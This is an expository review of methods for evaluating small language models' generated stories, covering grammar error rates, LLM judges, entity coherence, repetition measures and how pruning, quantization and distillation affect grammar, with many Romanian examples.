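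In a human evaluation, professional annotators rated 67.4% of METC's labels for English edits as good, compared with 71.1% of ERRANT's. In German, the figures were 78.7% for METC and 86.5% for a version of ERRANT adapted to that language. Annotators gave the same label the same rating in 65.1% of cases in English and 64.2% in German, and language models' ratings matched theirs about as often (62% to 71%). Matiddi and colleagues also tested Czech and Ukrainian, two inflected languages, but have no human ratings for them. In Ukrainian, GPT-5.4 rated 64.7% of METC's labels as good, compared with 78.7% of those from the larger model that had produced the training labels.

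These evaluations test only how well the programs describe edits, not whether the correction was right or complete. The error rate can be no more reliable than the correction, because the count leaves out errors the corrector missed and includes changes the corrector made to awkward but grammatical sentences.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can also use a language model to find errors. Nadăș and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the grammatical errors in each line of a fable and suggest corrections. They used the results only to compare their own models, because language models used as judges tend to favour longer texts and text that resembles their own output.

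*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests how well models detect errors in 30 languages, including Finnish and Basque but not Romanian, Turkish or Ukrainian. For each language, three linguists wrote sentences designed to mislead models, some correct and some with an error. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it and two other linguists confirmed that it was valid. The final test has the 50 hardest correct sentences and the 50 hardest incorrect ones in each language. For example, three of the five models accepted *Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen* ("We were supposed to go to Thailand"), which has the wrong form of the Finnish case for movement into a place. The correct form is *Thaimaahan*.

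The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect judgments and 0 means guessing. The best of the 53 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 0.36, and 29 did no better than guessing. On average, the models flagged 44% of the incorrect sentences and accepted 54% of the correct ones. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models accept many errors because native speakers often make them. If so, a model used as a judge may overlook the same non-standard forms that another model has learned from similar text.

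Models can also find errors where there are none. Of the valid error-free sentences outside the live test, 35% were wrongly flagged by at least two of the five models. The linguists were trying to provoke false alarms and were paid only for sentences that misled the models, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. On sentences not selected for difficulty, the models that Burkert and colleagues retested reached an MCC of 0.68 to 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest.

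Even good judges can give misleading counts when errors are rare. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect sentences, and the test contains equal numbers of each, an MCC of 0.94 corresponds to 97% accuracy and an MCC of 0.68 to 84%. The table shows what share of sentences such judges would flag.

| Sentences that contain an error | Flagged by a judge with 97% accuracy | Flagged by a judge with 84% accuracy |
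|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 21.8% | 29.6% |

In the first row, about 60% of the better judge's flags are false alarms. When the real error rate rises tenfold, the better judge's flag rate rises 4.5-fold and the other judge's only 1.7-fold.

### Adjusting for a judge's mistakes

If the judge's accuracy is known, it is possible to correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing, which for grammatical errors becomes:

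True error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of correct sentences that the judge accepts. For the weaker judge in the table, the corrected error rate is (0.174 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.84 − 1), or 2%. When errors are rare, small mistakes in these figures can change the result a lot. If the specificity were estimated at 0.85 instead of 0.84, the result would be 3.4%.

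Researchers estimate a judge's recall and specificity on sentences that people have labelled. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity flags 30% of items, and about 200 human labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so an interval of two points would require roughly 5,000.

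The correction still works if the labelled sentences contain errors more or less often than the test text, provided the judge is equally accurate on both. Its accuracy may differ when the texts come from different models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be transferred from one system to another. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new system produces acceptable answers 65% of the time, two points more than the old one. The judge recognizes 90% of the old system's acceptable answers but only 87% of the new one's, so the new system appears 0.25 points worse.

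*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting how much an LLM judge's quality differs between the models being compared. In its study of biology questions, several correction methods confidently picked the wrong model because the judge was almost useless for one of the two. Measuring such differences requires human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's consistency across test items, which researchers can calculate without labels, doesn't show how often or in which direction it errs.

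### How well human annotators agree

Human labels are also uncertain. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared error annotations by people and four language models on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. They treated one annotator's marks as the reference for another's and measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a figure between 0 and 1.

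| Type of error | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major error | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Spelling | 0.14 | 0.01–0.06 |

In the Romanian project, agreement on grammar was very low, both between people and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.19), and among people (0.18). Some of the disagreement may be about categories, since one person may mark a phrase as a grammatical error and another may call it awkward or a mistranslation.

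Annotators agree much better on the type of an error once a correction has shown them where it is. For *ArabiGEE* (2026), two annotators independently classified 1,000 pairs of incorrect and corrected Arabic words. Their F1 score was 0.80 for types of morphological error and 0.84 for syntactic ones, though it probably helped that they had designed the categories themselves. People almost always agreed in the Ukrainian test described earlier, where they only had to choose between two forms. Counts of errors in grammatical agreement may therefore be more reliable if every adjective or verb is marked in advance and annotators judge whether its form is right than if they have to find all the errors in a story.

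The total number of errors also depends on who counts them. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had language models mark errors in translations that professional translators had already annotated. In Czech, the models marked 1.4 errors per text and the translators 0.7. In Icelandic, the models marked 1.9 and the translators 2.5. The Icelandic texts therefore had 3.6 times as many errors as the Czech ones by the translators' count, but only 1.4 times as many by the models' count. An annotator that overcounts errors in one language and undercounts them in another can hide most of the difference between the two.

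Instructions also have a large effect on how many errors a model marks. In a separate task about factual errors in short summaries, Llama 3.3 marked 2.4 errors per text with the standard instructions, 3.4 without the detailed guidelines, and 0.8 when told to reason step by step.

Annotators also disagree when they give a text an overall rating. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026), two annotators per language rated the fluency of machine-written texts from 1 to 5. The correlation between their ratings ranged from 0.37 for Javanese to 0.77 for Acehnese.

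### Reporting an error rate

An error rate is much easier to interpret if it covers one type of error and is divided by the number of opportunities for that error. Spelling, style and agreement errors need separate figures, and so do major and minor errors. Almaghout and colleagues use a scoring formula that weights a major error at 5, a minor error at 1 and a punctuation error at 0.1. Two major errors therefore count as much as ten minor ones, although the two texts would read very differently. A wrong ending that leaves the meaning clear will often count as minor, the kind of error that language models are worst at detecting.

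Decoding settings matter because the same model can make many errors with plain sampling and none with greedy decoding. Texts should also be of similar length, since one error can lead to others later in a story. Errors in the same story are therefore not independent, so confidence intervals should treat each story, not each word, as one unit.

A report of an error count should include the checker's precision and recall. *TalkTag* (2026), a program that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech, has a precision of 86.0% and a recall of 75.5% on its main test. Multiplying the number of flags by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of the real number of errors. Without this adjustment, TalkTag's count would be about 12% too low. Precision and recall should be measured on a hand-checked sample of the same text, because precision falls when errors become rarer, even if the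 checker hasn't changed.

Running a grammar checker on well-edited human writing shows how many flags to expect in good text. If the checker flags 8 errors per 1,000 words in carefully edited stories and 12 in a model's stories, most of the model's flags may be false alarms. Pratapa and colleagues found that the best systems translating into German and Russian in 2018 and 2019 scored about as well as human translations. The systems' output may have been as grammatical as the human translations, or the remaining differences may have been too small for the parser to detect.

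In an invented example, a model writes 100 Romanian stories of 250 words each at a temperature of 0.8. The stories contain 6,000 agreement opportunities, and the checker flags 300 of them, or 5%, as errors. In a hand-checked sample, the checker has 90% precision and 60% recall, so the estimated error count is 300 × 0.90 / 0.60 = 450, or 7.5% of opportunities. If the same procedure gives 1% for human-written stories of the same kind, the difference of 6.5 percentage points is much more informative than a LanguageTool score of 0.988.

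## How is the coherence of a generated story checked?

A grammatical story can still make little sense. Its hero may change names halfway through, or the same event may happen three times. Some checks count the mentions of each character or track characters from sentence to sentence. Others test whether a model ranks a fitting ending above a poor one, or have a stronger model grade the story.

### Short stories as test material

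In early 2023, models with around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely keep an English text consistent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, asked whether the breadth of the training text was the cause, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to store many facts as well as learn the language. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories using only words that three- and four-year-olds usually understand. To vary the stories, they required each one to include a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words. After training on these stories, models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write several consistent paragraphs.

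To grade a model, Eldan and Li gave it about 50 story openings, usually cut off mid-sentence, and sampled ten continuations of each. GPT-4 assessed each continuation as if a student had written it, then marked it out of 10 for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The table shows 12-layer models. Their width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model.

| Width | Held-out loss | Grammar | Consistency |
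|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.02 | 6.19 | 4.75 |
| 128 | 1.62 | 7.25 | 7.20 |
| 256 | 1.34 | 7.80 | 8.38 |
| 512 | 1.19 | 8.46 | 9.11 |
| 768 | 1.18 | 8.30 | 9.20 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | – | 8.75 | 9.93 |

Grammar and consistency scores generally rise as the loss falls, and grammar levels off sooner. Small differences in these scores mean little; for example, an eight-layer model with a width of 768 had the same loss as the 12-layer one but scored 8.62 for grammar instead of 8.30.

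Models with similar losses could differ in how well they followed instructions. A one-layer model with a width of 1,024 had a loss of 1.49, and a four-layer model with a width of 256 had a loss of 1.47. Eldan and Li also trained both designs on stories that begin with instructions, such as a plot summary. GPT-4 scored the one-layer design 6.1 for following the instructions and the four-layer design 8.1.

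### From English to other languages

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) produced two million stories each in English and Japanese. In *Regional Tiny Stories*, Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write 2.2 million stories each in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali, and had GPT-4o grade 3,000 stories from each model they trained. From their smallest Hindi model to their largest, the loss fell from 1.41 to 0.51, the context score rose from 5.7 to 7.7, and the grammar score rose from 8.0 to 8.9.

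Even the smallest models got high marks for grammar, which could mean that grammar is easy to learn from simple stories. GPT-4o may also have missed errors, as many models did in the 30-language test described earlier. Patil and colleagues did not have people check its grades.

Patil and colleagues also compared three tokenizers. With OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-2, the Hindi model had the lowest loss, 0.149 per token, but also the lowest marks. With the Indian tokenizer Sarvam, the loss was 0.518 and the marks were the highest overall. Losses per token are not comparable across tokenizers, so these results don't support the researchers' interpretation that the model with GPT-2's tokenizer predicted better without writing better. That tokenizer, built for English, cuts Hindi letters into pieces, and once a model has the first piece of a letter, the rest is easy to predict.

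A Hindi model trained on translations of TinyStories scored 6.4 overall, compared with 8.2 for the same design trained on stories written in Hindi. GPT-4o may give higher marks to text from a smaller model in the same family, which wrote the Hindi stories, but translation also introduces errors. *Multilingual TinyStories* (Halder and Mukherjee, 2026) contains 132,942 stories in 17 Indian languages. The stories in ten of those languages were machine-translated from Gujarati. In one sample story, a candle reassures a frightened character with a phrase that apparently means "I can bear it" but contains the Gujarati word for "signature". In the Nepali and Sanskrit versions, the candle takes a signature, and a grammar checker would accept the sentence because it is grammatical.

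### How entity coherence works

The Romanian models of Nadăș and colleagues also learned from translated stories. In earlier work, the team had noticed that models sometimes relied too heavily on a single protagonist, and it designed the entity coherence score to detect this. One program finds the entities in a story, meaning its characters and other named things. A second program, called a lemmatizer, reduces each mention to its dictionary form. The researchers then count the mentions of each entity and calculate the Shannon entropy of the counts, which is highest when all entities have equally many. Finally, they normalize the result to lie between 0 and 1. The usual way to do this is to divide by the highest possible entropy, ln k for k entities:

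E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Here pᵢ is the share of all mentions that belong to entity i. The stories in the table are invented.

| Story | Mentions per entity | Entropy | Score E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal characters | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.386 | 1.00 |
| One hero and three others | 14, 2, 2, 2 | 0.940 | 0.68 |
| The same hero, with each form counted separately | 7, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1.665 | 0.93 |
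| Two equal characters | 9, 9 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| The same two and a passer-by | 9, 9, 1 | 0.863 | 0.79 |

The third row shows why a language with case endings needs the lemmatizer. A Romanian story whose hero is a fox may call it *vulpea* ("the fox") seven times, *vulpii* ("of the fox" or "to the fox") four times and *vulpe* ("fox") three times, where English would use *fox* each time. Without the lemmatizer, the program would treat these forms as three characters, and a story dominated by one hero would look well balanced.

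The lemmatizer may fail on words that a model has garbled. If it counts one misspelled mention as a new character, the score of the first story drops from 1.00 to 0.94. The same error on one mention of the hero in the second story raises the score from 0.68 to 0.70. Programs that look for names also usually skip pronouns, and Romanian often omits pronouns because the verb ending shows the person. A story that names the fox once and then relies on verb endings therefore has a lower count for the fox than one that repeats *vulpea* in every sentence.

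A text can score high on entity coherence without having a plot. Repeating "The fox greeted the wolf. The bear greeted the crow." five times produces a text that mentions each animal five times and scores 1.00. A fable about one fox that learns a lesson scores lower, and shuffling its sentences does not change the score. Nadăș and colleagues warn that repetition can inflate the score, and they use it only alongside other measures to detect extreme imbalance. One of their models, compressed to 6 bits per weight, scored high on it although its Romanian was poor.

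It is unclear whether balance makes a story more coherent. Petersen, Simonsen and colleagues (2015), in *Entropy and Graph Based Modelling of Document Coherence using Discourse Entities*, assume the opposite. They reason that a text drifts from its topic as new entities appear, so they use the inverse of the entropy as the coherence score and divide it by the highest value in the collection. If a collection contained only the first two stories in the table, the simplest version of their method would give the hero story 1.00 and the balanced one 0.68, exactly reversing the scores. The paper that Nadăș and colleagues cite as a precedent for their version is about why the most probable answer to a question isn't always right. They report no comparison with human ratings of coherence.

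### Following characters from sentence to sentence

The entity grid also records what each character does in each sentence. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, use a table with a row for every sentence and a column for every entity. Each cell shows whether the entity is the subject (S), the object (O), present in some other role (X) or absent (–). This is the grid for a four-sentence story:

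| Sentence | Fox | Crow | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A fox saw a crow. | S | O | – |
| 2. The fox praised the crow. | S | O | – |
| 3. The crow dropped some cheese. | – | S | O |
| 4. The fox ate the cheese. | S | – | O |

Reading down each column gives the transitions between neighbouring sentences. The crow, for example, is the object in two sentences, then the subject, then absent. Each cell has four possible entries, so there are 16 types of transition between two sentences, and the share of each type describes the text. A program learns from examples which mixtures of transitions are typical of coherent texts.

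Suppose the sentences appear in the order 1, 4, 2, 3, so that the fox eats the cheese before the crow drops it. The entity coherence score is 0.99 in both orders, but the grid differs. The cheese is mentioned, then absent, then mentioned again, and in two of nine transitions an entity that was an object in one sentence is absent from the next, compared with none in the original order.

Researchers traditionally test coherence models on this task of distinguishing a text from a copy with shuffled sentences, as *Multi-Task Learning for Coherence Modeling* (2019) explains. But language models rarely write sentences in random order, so success on this test doesn't show that a method can grade their stories. The grid also ignores the words themselves. If the fox had painted the cheese instead of eating it, every cell would stay the same. *Coherence Models for Dialogue* (2018) criticizes the grid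 for capturing only patterns across adjacent sentences. According to *BBScore* (2023), the grid easily becomes too sparse in long or informal texts, because most cells are empty.

Later methods address some of these weaknesses. One connects all sentences that share an entity, even distant ones, and *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) adds the logical links between sentences. *Coherence Modeling of Asynchronous Conversations* (2018) reports that recognizing references, such as "she" for the fox, significantly improved Barzilay and Lapata's results on two of three tasks.

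The grid relies on a parser to distinguish subjects from objects. Turkish often marks the object with a case ending, so if a model omits the ending, the parser may record a second subject. A grammatical error can therefore change the grid, but the grid doesn't show that the change came from an error.

### Choosing the right ending

The Story Cloze Test, published in 2016, can detect errors in meaning. It presents the first four sentences of an English story and two possible last sentences, only one of which fits. Researchers can compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two endings, much as they do with minimal pairs.

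The two endings differ in meaning, unlike the sentences in a well-built minimal pair, so one may be more probable because people write it more often. Suppose a stock ending such as "They were all happy" has a log-probability of −7 nats on its own and −6 after the story, while the fitting ending has −18 on its own and −12 after the story. The model gives the stock ending the higher probability in both cases, but the story makes the fitting ending about 400 times more probable and the stock ending only about three times. Comparing these increases corrects for how common each ending is.

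Eldan and Li let models write the ending of a story. In one opening, Lily likes cats and dogs, but her mother says no to a dog, "so instead she asked". A model with 33 million parameters continued with "her dad for a cat", while a model with 2.5 million wrote "her mom if she could have a dog". Both endings are grammatical, but only the first fits the story. A person or another model has to judge such endings.

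### How reliable are language models as judges of coherence?

The best evidence on judges of short fables comes from English. In *TF1-EN-3M* (Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues, 2026), three open models rated 1,000 fables written by ten models for grammar, creativity, moral clarity and fit with the prompt. The judges barely agreed on individual fables. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.00 to 0.21. The judges also disagreed about which fables were better, as the correlations between their ratings were only 0.07 to 0.36, although correlations tend to be low when all the texts are of similar quality. The paper attributes the low agreement to some judges being stricter than others, but a difference in strictness doesn't lower a correlation.

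Averages over 100 fables per model were much more consistent. The panel's ranking of the ten models had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the ranking by OpenAI's o4-mini, so only five of the 45 possible pairs were in a different order. An LLM judge can therefore help choose between models even if its grade for a single story is unreliable.

The evidence for Romanian is thinner. In *Building Large-Scale English–Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to rate translated fables for accuracy, fluency, coherence, style and cultural fit. Because the top-rated translations came from o3, a model in the same family, they repeated part of the test with Grok-3-mini, which is from a different company. On a scale from 1 to 5, o3's lead over the team's own best model shrank from 0.10 to 0.07, and its lead over a compressed version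 of that model shrank from 0.10 to 0.02. Some bias towards o3 in o3-mini's ratings would explain this, but the differences are tiny.

A Romanian linguist then compared three translations of each of 40 fables without knowing which system had written them. The linguist's order of preference broadly matched the automatic ranking. This was an easy test for the judge, with only one reader and three systems of clearly different quality. Translations also take their plot from the original, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a judge recognizes an incoherent plot.

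A sample story from Patil and colleagues suggests that a model can score well and still write with obvious faults. The story, by a Hindi model with about 5 million parameters, uses the word for "toy" about 20 times, and near the end a toy makes "the toys of their toys" more beautiful. Models of this size averaged 7.5 to 8.0 out of 10 for fluency. When asked to compare the story with one of its own, GPT-4o described both as similar in structure and written in simple, accessible Hindi.

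Judges also tend to give similar scores to texts of different quality. Nadăș and colleagues had fables generated from 100 Romanian prompts scored for coherence. Their uncompressed small model averaged 4.09 out of 5, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 4.77. The small model fell 0.91 points short of a perfect score, about four times GPT-4.1-mini's shortfall of 0.23, although the team describes its models as within about 10% of much larger ones.

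Under the rubric for their main evaluation, the judge rates one line of text at a time, from 0 to 100. If a line contains only part of a story, the judge can't detect inconsistencies between lines, such as a fox in the second line becoming a wolf by the ninth.

### Measuring repetition

Distinct-n and Self-BLEU need neither a judge nor a list of characters. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The greeting story from above has 50 words but only six different ones, so its Distinct-1 is 0.12, although its entity coherence is perfect. Distinct-1 averaged 0.45 in a sample of 10,000 English fables from *TF1-EN-3M*, even though they are about 325 words long and longer texts tend to repeat more words. The same paper reports 0.60 in a separate test of the model that wrote the fables, presumably because it counted differently, so values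 from different calculations shouldn't be compared.

Self-BLEU detects repetition between stories. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores how many short word sequences a text shares with one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each of a model's stories against its other stories and averages the results. The average is high for a model that keeps writing nearly the same story, even if that story is excellent. The ten models in the English study scored between 0.32 and 0.40. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest Self-BLEU but also above-average Distinct-1, so a model can vary its words within a story while reusing phrases across stories.

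Inflection distorts both measures. Halder and Mukherjee had the same model write stories in Malayalam and Punjabi with the same kinds of prompts, and Distinct-1 was 0.171 for Malayalam and 0.047 for Punjabi. Malayalam attaches many suffixes to its words, and each combination counts as a new word, while Punjabi more often uses separate words. The Punjabi stories may also be more alike, since a comparison of their meanings found them more similar too. Within a single language, a grammatical error can improve the score. If a story uses *bătrână* ("old") twice for a fox and the model gets one ending wrong, the misspelled form counts as a new word and Distinct-1 rises.

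Patil and colleagues found that ROUGE, another measure of shared words, was always zero for Bengali stories with similar meanings. They attribute this to the many ways an inflected language can express the same idea. A more likely explanation is that the software discarded the Bengali letters, since two stories in the same language almost always share some common words.

### When an ending decides who is meant

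Entity coherence can't measure grammar, because the lemmatizer removes the endings and the count ignores adjectives and verbs. A story with every adjective in the wrong gender gets the same score as its corrected version. An LLM judge is given the endings, but it usually grades grammar and coherence in the same answer, so one grade may influence the other. Patil and colleagues found that context and grammar grades were correlated in Marathi, which could be due to the stories or the judge.

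In languages with grammatical gender, some errors affect only coherence. The Romanian *Vulpea s-a întâlnit cu lupul. Era obosită.* means "The fox met the wolf. She was tired." Because Romanian can drop the pronoun, only the feminine ending of *obosită* shows that the fox is the tired one. With the masculine *obosit*, the wolf is tired. Both versions are grammatical, so a rule-based checker would accept either. Both also mention each animal once, so the entity score is the same. But if the story has said that the wolf ran all night while the fox slept, *obosită* is a mistake. Minimal pairs could test whether a model gives *obosit* the higher probability after such a beginning.

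## Does compression damage grammar before the loss shows it?

Compression makes a trained model smaller or faster, and a common check on the result is its perplexity on held-out text. If compression could ruin a model's inflection while barely raising its loss, this check would miss the damage. Nadăș and colleagues write that they discarded some pruned versions of their Romanian fable model that had this problem, but their published results don't confirm that it occurred. Stronger studies show that compression can do damage that the loss doesn't reflect, but nearly all of them measure abilities other than grammar.

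### Three ways to shrink a model

Pruning removes or disables parts of a network, either whole units such as neurons or individual weights. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, describe the simplest version, which rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size. With N bits per weight, the step size is:

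Δ = largest absolute weight / (2^(N−1) − 1)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.93, the step at 8 bits is 0.0073, and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.051. At 6 bits the same weight becomes 0.06, and at 4 bits or fewer it becomes 0. More advanced methods such as GPTQ run a small sample of text, called calibration text, through the model and choose the rounding to suit that text.

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Nadăș and colleagues trained their student mainly to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, and added the ordinary cross-entropy loss at a tenth of the weight.

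The divergence can reveal grammatical differences that the ordinary loss does not. Suppose the next word is *bună* ("good", feminine), and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.60, with 0.38 on *frumoasă* ("beautiful", feminine) and 0.02 on the wrong form *bun*. One student copies these values, while another gives *bună* 0.60 but splits the rest evenly between *frumoasă* and *bun*. Both have a loss of 0.51 nats on this token. The divergence is zero for the first student and 0.20 nats for the second, so distillation would push the second away from the wrong ending.

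### The Romanian pruning experiment

The original Romanian model has 51.65 million parameters in six layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 1,365 feed-forward neurons, which process each token separately. Nadăș and colleagues switched off various shares of the heads and neurons, without retraining the model, and measured the loss on held-out fables. The loss rose smoothly, and more steeply for heads than for neurons. They chose to switch off 50% of the neurons and 30% of the heads, which raised the loss by 26–27%.

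That is a large increase. The loss would rise from 0.89 nats at the end of training to about 1.13, and the perplexity from 2.4 to 3.1. If agreement decided 20% of the tokens and accounted for the whole rise, the typical probability of a correct ending could fall from 0.98 to 0.30, but if agreement accounted for none of it, the model's grammar would be as good as before. The researchers therefore had good reason to test grammar separately.

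They write that they did so, using agreement accuracy, error rates and entity coherence, and that they rejected settings whose loss held up but whose grammar or narrative structure suffered disproportionately. However, the paper doesn't identify any of these settings. It describes the agreement tests but gives no agreement accuracy for any model, pruned or not. Its appendix sets out the pruning procedure step by step but gives only cross-entropy and perplexity measurements.

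According to the appendix, the team chose the strongest pruning that kept the rise in loss within 20–30%. If so, they can't have rejected a stronger setting within that limit because of its grammar. At most, they could have used the grammar tests to choose between settings of similar strength, such as one with fewer neurons and one with fewer heads.

The claim may still be true. Attention heads have to carry a noun's gender to its adjective, so removing the heads that do this could plausibly hurt agreement more than it hurts prediction in general. But to show this, the paper would have to report the loss and the agreement accuracy of at least one rejected setting.

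*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with about three billion parameters. Removing half of its individual weights began to reduce its linguistic competence but barely changed how well its internal activity matched recordings of people's brains. These results are preliminary, and the measure that barely changed was not the loss.

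Nadăș and colleagues used the pruned networks only as a guide to how small a model could be. They then trained a student model with 26.45 million parameters, six heads and 1,024 neurons per layer. An LLM judge rated the student's fluency 3.96 out of 5 and its coherence 4.03, compared with 4.28 and 4.09 for the original. The researchers describe its style as simpler but its syntax as stable. In *o căprioară curajoasă* ("a brave deer"), for example, the article and the adjective are both correctly feminine. Because the student was trained separately, its grammar is not evidence about the settings they rejected.

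### The 6-bit model's errors

Nadăș and colleagues also quantized the original model. The 8-bit version behaved almost as before, but the 6-bit version made many more errors and the LLM judge rated it lower. Its loss was also worse, so the loss reflected the damage, although it couldn't show that agreement was affected. Entity coherence was misleading because it was unusually high for the 6-bit model.

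One of its stories introduces an eagle with *Vulturul era mic și puternic* ("The eagle was small and strong"), using the masculine adjectives that *vultur* requires. Later the eagle realizes that he *nu era atât de puternică* ("was not so strong"), with the same adjective in the feminine. Because the model got the first sentence right, a minimal pair based on it might not reveal the problem. The later clause is harder because Romanian omits the pronoun, which leaves no masculine word next to the adjective. A rule-based checker could also miss the error, since the feminine would be correct if the eagle were thinking about a fox.

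In another sample, *cioara vicleană* ("the cunning crow") shares her plan with the cunning crow and shows her another way to her treasure. The adjectives agree with their nouns, but the same crow is both speaker and listener. Nadăș and colleagues use this passage to show how repetition inflates entity coherence, though the earlier examples showed that extra mentions of one character tend to lower the score.

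Repetition raises the entity coherence score if it affects all the characters equally or crowds out minor ones. Crowding out is plausible for the 6-bit model, because the researchers also suggest that it reuses a smaller set of characters. The student's score improved too, and they suggest that distillation made its stories better organized. We can't tell from the score alone whether repetition or better organization raised it in either model.

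All the test texts are synthetic and follow the same template as the training stories. This makes versions of the model easier to compare, but the results give little evidence of how the model handles other kinds of Romanian. Romanian-speaking researchers with linguistic training read samples of the output, but the team did not run a large human evaluation.

### When gains and losses cancel out

Compression makes some predictions worse and others better, so an average can stay the same while many individual results change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* with MMLU, an English multiple-choice test covering many subjects. When they quantized the chat version of Llama 2 13B to 4 bits with GPTQ, its accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points, but 6.49% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, so about 3.3% of all answers became wrong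 and about 3.2% became right.

The model had lower confidence in its wrong answers, so quantization changed 14.4% of them, compared with 6.1% of the right ones. Before compression, the average gap in probability between its first and second choices was 0.44 when it was wrong and 0.72 when it was right.

Agreement tests leave less room for such a balance. A model that gets 98% of agreement decisions right has only 2% left to correct. If compression turned 3% of all decisions from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by at least one percentage point.

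Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity has the same weakness. On Wikipedia text, they found that quantization raised the log-probabilities of some tokens and lowered those of others in a roughly symmetrical pattern. To illustrate what this pattern could hide, they added random noise to a model's log-probabilities. The table shows their results, except for the last column, which is derived from the divergence.

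| Standard deviation of the noise | Reported perplexity | Text tokens that were the model's top choice | Divergence from the original | Perplexity if probabilities add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 61.3% | 0 | 5.70 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 58.2% | 0.20 nats | about 7 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 42.5% | 1.86 nats | about 37 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 21.5% | 5.67 nats | about 1,650 |

The constant perplexity in the second column is possible only if the noisy probabilities no longer add up to 1. A real model, quantized or not, always rescales its probabilities so that they do. With independent noise that averages zero, this rescaling raises the loss by the average logarithm of the scaling factor, which is also the average divergence from the original model. The experiment therefore greatly overstates how much damage perplexity can hide. Dutta and colleagues present the noise only as an analogy and say it is unclear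 how accurately it represents real compression.

Smaller changes can still go unnoticed. Weak noise raises the loss in proportion to the square of its standard deviation, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would add only about 0.008 nats. The same noise would still reverse about a quarter of the choices between two endings with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, but practically none between endings at 0.98 and 0.02. Compression is therefore most likely to change endings the model was already unsure of, although some of these changes will correct errors.

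Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting the share of flipped answers and the divergence from the original model alongside accuracy and perplexity. The divergence is never negative at any token, so it can't cancel out across tokens the way changes in loss can. Developers can also measure it, unlike the excess loss discussed earlier, by comparing the compressed model directly with the original.

This comparison yields a guarantee for grammar. If K is the average divergence per token and agreement decides a share f of the tokens, Pinsker's inequality gives:

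Average rise in the probability of wrong endings ≤ √(K / 2f)

With a divergence of 0.001 nats and f = 20%, the rise is at most five percentage points. This limit applies to predictions on existing text, so the differences could be larger once a model is continuing text that contains its own errors.

Free generation seemed to suffer more than multiple-choice accuracy in one large model that Dutta and colleagues tested. After 4-bit quantization with another method, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.78 percentage points, while GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers in English conversations fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10. But the 13-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 6.52 to 6.81 with the same method, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's ratings. They did not count grammatical errors.

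### Testing the right language

Sometimes the loss does reveal the damage, but only in a language that the developer didn't test. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) quantized two models with about three billion parameters to 3 bits, using only English calibration text. The table shows perplexity for some of the nine languages tested.

| Language | Qwen2.5-3B before | Qwen2.5-3B after | Increase | Increase in Llama 3.2 3B |
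|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.71 | 18.56 | 1.35 times | 1.39 times |
| French | 10.00 | 16.39 | 1.64 times | 1.71 times |
| Russian | 5.90 | 12.51 | 2.12 times | 2.39 times |
| Chinese | 13.10 | 31.31 | 2.39 times | 2.89 times |
| Korean | 7.98 | 27.85 | 3.49 times | 3.00 times |
| Arabic | 7.99 | 34.91 | 4.37 times | 3.65 times |

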